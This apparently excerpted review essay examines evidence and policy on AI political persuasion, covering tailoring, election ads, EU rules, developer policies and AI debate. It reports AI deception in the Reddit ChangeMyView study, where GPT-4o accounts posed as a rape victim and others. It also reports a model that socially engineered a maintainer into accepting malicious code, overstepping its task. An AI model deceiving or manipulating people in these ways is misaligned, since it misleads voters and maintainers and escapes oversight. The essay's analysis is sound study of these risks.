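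Foreign influence operations seem to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Javaid (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the midterms in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico was among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (fake AI-generated footage of real people), and he still won the race for senator in Texas.

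Election results are weak evidence about whether AI can persuade people, because we don't know what would have happened without it. If the ads helped the Republicans by one point while the economy cost them five, they would still have done worse than expected. Conversations may also have reached too few voters to show up in polls, however well they worked. A rough calculation shows why:

average shift among all voters = share of voters who have a conversation × average shift per conversation

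In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average shift per conversation was 9.4 percentage points. If conversations outside the laboratory worked equally well, the results would be:

| | 1% of voters have a conversation | 25% of voters have a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift among all voters | 0.09 pp | 2.4 pp |
| Part of it due to tailoring to a profile | 0.004 pp | 0.1 pp |

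No poll could detect a shift of 0.09 points. Even these figures overstate the effect, because they leave out the opposing campaign's chatbots and much of the effect fades within a month or so. The figures show that how many people a campaign reaches matters far more than the extra persuasion researchers have measured from tailoring.

Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap between the laboratory and real politics mainly to attention. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read long, informative messages, often for pay, whereas a canvasser has only a moment to get someone's attention. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Weakly held beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because conversations with AI also weakened conspiracy beliefs that people considered extremely important.

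People's reluctance to talk politics with a machine looks like a serious obstacle. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also trusts real-world impressions more than the experiments. Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This need not contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include getting attention, building relationships and starting new ideologies. AI could easily be better than an expert at changing a listener's mind but still be worse at getting people's attention.

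### Replies to the sceptics

The best evidence against the sceptics is a project Linch describes, in which University of Zurich researchers secretly used GPT-4o to post on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, whose users hadn't signed up for an experiment. The GPT-4o accounts did better than about 98% of users. Earlier, when OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, it did better than only about 78%, so the ratings may have underestimated how persuasive it would be.

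The accounts also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Ethical rules usually keep researchers from testing such methods, but a dishonest persuader would have no reason to avoid them. So experiments may overestimate how much attention people pay and underestimate what a persuader is willing to do. However, people are unusually easy to persuade on ChangeMyView because they go there to read opposing arguments.

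Another reply is that attention is a problem only for a persuader who has to interrupt people. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could influence a person, their allies and most of the information they see, and that the person might be unable to avoid it. Somebody who has relied on an AI adviser for years may not check its advice on a new subject. The failure of a few political ads is weak evidence against this possibility. But it is a prediction about future systems, and it assumes that the systems or their owners will try to mislead people.

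Campaigns may also get better at using AI. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. More data hasn't helped much in experiments so far, but those experiments couldn't test one way it might help.

Researchers usually give every participant a message to read, so they can't tell whether tailoring makes people more likely to read it. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1,700 reply. If mentioning each person's main concern doubled the number of replies, it would roughly double the campaign's total effect, even if the conversations were no more persuasive. Personalizing the conversations instead would add less than 5% to that effect. There is little evidence that tailoring gets more people to respond, and personality-matched ads for the beauty retailer got no more clicks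 than mismatched ones. But if attention is the main obstacle, researchers should test whether tailoring increases it.

### Harms that depend on the size of the effect

Some of the feared harms require AI to be much more persuasive than other methods, or to reach many more people. For example, a party whose opponents had no comparable AI system might win an election it would otherwise have lost. If both parties use equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, as the effects of opposing TV ads often do.

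The outcome also depends on who has access to persuasive AI. A government that controlled the only widely used chatbot could shift opinion with little opposition, even without profiling anyone. The danger in that case comes from one-sided control, and tailoring adds little to it.

People are already using AI to try to influence others. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups that use it to recruit. AISI cautions that these examples don't show how well the influence works.

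### Harms that do not need a stronger message

Tailoring can do harm even if a tailored message persuades people no better than a generic one. The simplest case is a contradictory promise. In a scenario from King's College London, a local candidate's AI system talks to voters about housing on social media. Suppose it tells tenants that the candidate will limit rents and tells landlords that the candidate won't. An honest promise to build more homes might have impressed both groups just as much, but at least one of them has now voted for a policy it won't get.

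Politicians made contradictory promises long before AI, and a campaign could do it with a few leaflets. But a chatbot can hold thousands of private conversations, and perhaps nobody in the campaign will know what the chatbot has promised. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, told NPR that a chatbot could give out false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

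Private messages also make it harder for anyone to check or answer a claim. If a candidate says on television that crime has doubled, journalists can look up the figures and the opponent can reply. The opponent may never hear the claim if a chatbot makes it privately to 300 worried people. A campaign could publish its chatbot's conversations, but that would expose what voters had said. It could instead publish the chatbot's instructions and let journalists question the chatbot. They would catch many false claims, but not everything the chatbot might tell a particular person.

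A third harm is that persuaders can pick out people who are easy to exploit. For example, an online casino might offer a free bet to someone who has just lost heavily. The offer could be the same for everyone, and the harm would come from choosing when to send it and to whom. A message's average effect is a poor guide to this danger, because the message could ruin a few people while hardly affecting most.

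Finally, tailoring gives organisations a reason to collect private information. A voter who mentions an illness while asking a campaign's chatbot about health policy has disclosed it to a political organisation, even if the campaign never writes a better message as a result. The organisation could sell the information or lose it to hackers. Inaccurate profiles can also do harm if they lead a campaign to ignore people it has mistakenly classified as impossible to persuade.

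None of these harms depends on tailored messages persuading people better than generic ones, so the argument doesn't need its third premise. Without that premise, though, it supports only the weaker conclusion that tailored AI persuasion can deceive people, avoid scrutiny and invade their privacy, not that people are powerless to resist it.

### When tailoring helps the listener

Tailoring a message can also help the person who receives it. A nurse who works nights and a retired man with a bad knee may both need more exercise, but advice to go jogging every morning would suit neither. Tailoring the advice to each of them would change what it recommends. Most of the experiments on AI persuasion fixed the conclusion in advance and tailored only the case for it, so their small gains don't show how much people could benefit from advice that fits their lives. However, earlier reviews of health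 messages matched to people's characteristics found only small average effects.

Campaign chatbots also have benefits. Convos, another company in the business, told NPR that its chatbot answers within 30 seconds in any language. This could help a voter who speaks little English and may never have met a volunteer who could answer a question about the candidate's tax plan.

Correcting conspiracy theories is the best-tested benefit, although the same method can also spread them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues found that the truth had some advantages. Large changes in belief were more common after conversations against a conspiracy theory than after conversations promoting one, and a later correction could undo the effect of a conversation that had promoted one. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved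 greatly after conversations against a theory but changed little after conversations promoting one.

Tailored persuasion is harmful when the persuader deceives people, exploits a weakness or uses information they didn't agree to share. So the premise about harm is false if it means that tailored persuasion is always harmful. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

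### What the law restricts

The European Union's AI Act makes roughly this distinction. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

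Both bans address the premise about harm and do not cover ordinary tailoring. A chatbot that picks true arguments to suit a voter's interests would be legal under Article 5. One that pretends to be the voter's doctor is deceptive, but a regulator would have to show that it impaired the voter's decision and that significant harm was likely. It is unclear whether a vote based on a false promise counts as such harm. The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, but this adds duties rather than a ban.

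EU rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, deal more directly with tailoring. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from the person directly and that person explicitly consented to its use for this purpose. It may not build profiles from especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions. By limiting the data persuaders can use, these rules address the premise that they can infer people's differences. Political ads must also carry a notice of who paid and whether the ad was targeted, and a public archive of online ads makes it easier to compare what a party tells different groups.

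The EU's political advertising rules fit ads better than conversations. If a voter tells a chatbot about a worry over rent, the chatbot can use that worry in its next reply without any stored profile, and the conversation won't appear in an archive of ads. The rules may also limit exposure to political ads in a way lawmakers didn't intend, because Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

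The United States has no federal rules on AI in political ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads that don't disclose their use of AI. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose this (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first text message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

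Such notices address harm by making deception harder, and they may reduce exposure if people stop replying. They probably won't make the messages much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that an AI would try to change their minds did not clearly make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party reduced persuasion more. A notice that names the campaign behind a chatbot might therefore protect people better than one that only mentions AI.

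### What developers restrict

AI companies have two kinds of policy that could cover persuasion. Safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

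Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. The 2025 revision of Anthropic's usage policy prohibits deceptive political uses and voter targeting by campaigns.

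A threshold like DeepMind's addresses harm from unusually strong persuasion, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot of ordinary ability that makes contradictory promises. Usage policies can prohibit those promises. They also address the premises about cost and exposure by making the best models harder to use for political targeting. OpenAI's choice to rely on usage rules is therefore reasonable if the main danger is misuse by customers, but harder to defend if models might manipulate people without a customer asking them to. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering on an open-source project's maintainer to get malicious code accepted.

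Companies can't enforce usage policies on open models that people run on their own computers, because they can't see or stop what those people do. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik expects propagandists to prefer these models for that reason. The methods that have increased persuasion most, such as prompting a model to give more information, also work on open models.

Developers can still make misuse harder by training models to refuse. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while other leading models complied. Refusal works best when a request is plainly harmful, but a campaign's request for a friendly message about pensions to a retired teacher looks the same whether or not the campaign is sending the opposite message to someone else.

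### Letting two AIs argue

A safeguard can let the listener also hear from an opponent, instead of restricting the persuader. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with strong prior beliefs. Their judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and decided whether factual claims about it were true. Some read a debate in which two AI systems argued for opposite answers. Others consulted a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer.

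Judges were about 10% more accurate with the debate than with the single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The improvement was larger among judges with mainstream beliefs (15.2%) than among sceptics (4.7%), whose prior beliefs were more likely to be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also had language models play judges with different beliefs. These models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for a model with no assigned beliefs. Simulated judges may be useful for checking the work of other AI systems, but this result doesn't show that debate would protect human voters any better.

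Debate addresses the premise about harm, because a misleading argument does less damage if someone points out its flaws. Debate could also expose contradictory promises, if the opposing system knew what the first system had told other people. It works best on questions with a correct answer. If Maria and Tom disagree about taxes because they rank equality and economic freedom differently, a debate can correct their factual errors but can't settle which value matters more.

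Its protection also depends on the opponent being honest and about equally capable. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that debate between powerful AI systems would reliably reveal their lies, even if the systems weren't cooperating with each other. People also have to choose to read both sides. Rahman and colleagues' judges did so as part of a study, but a campaign has no reason to include its opponent's chatbot in the conversation.
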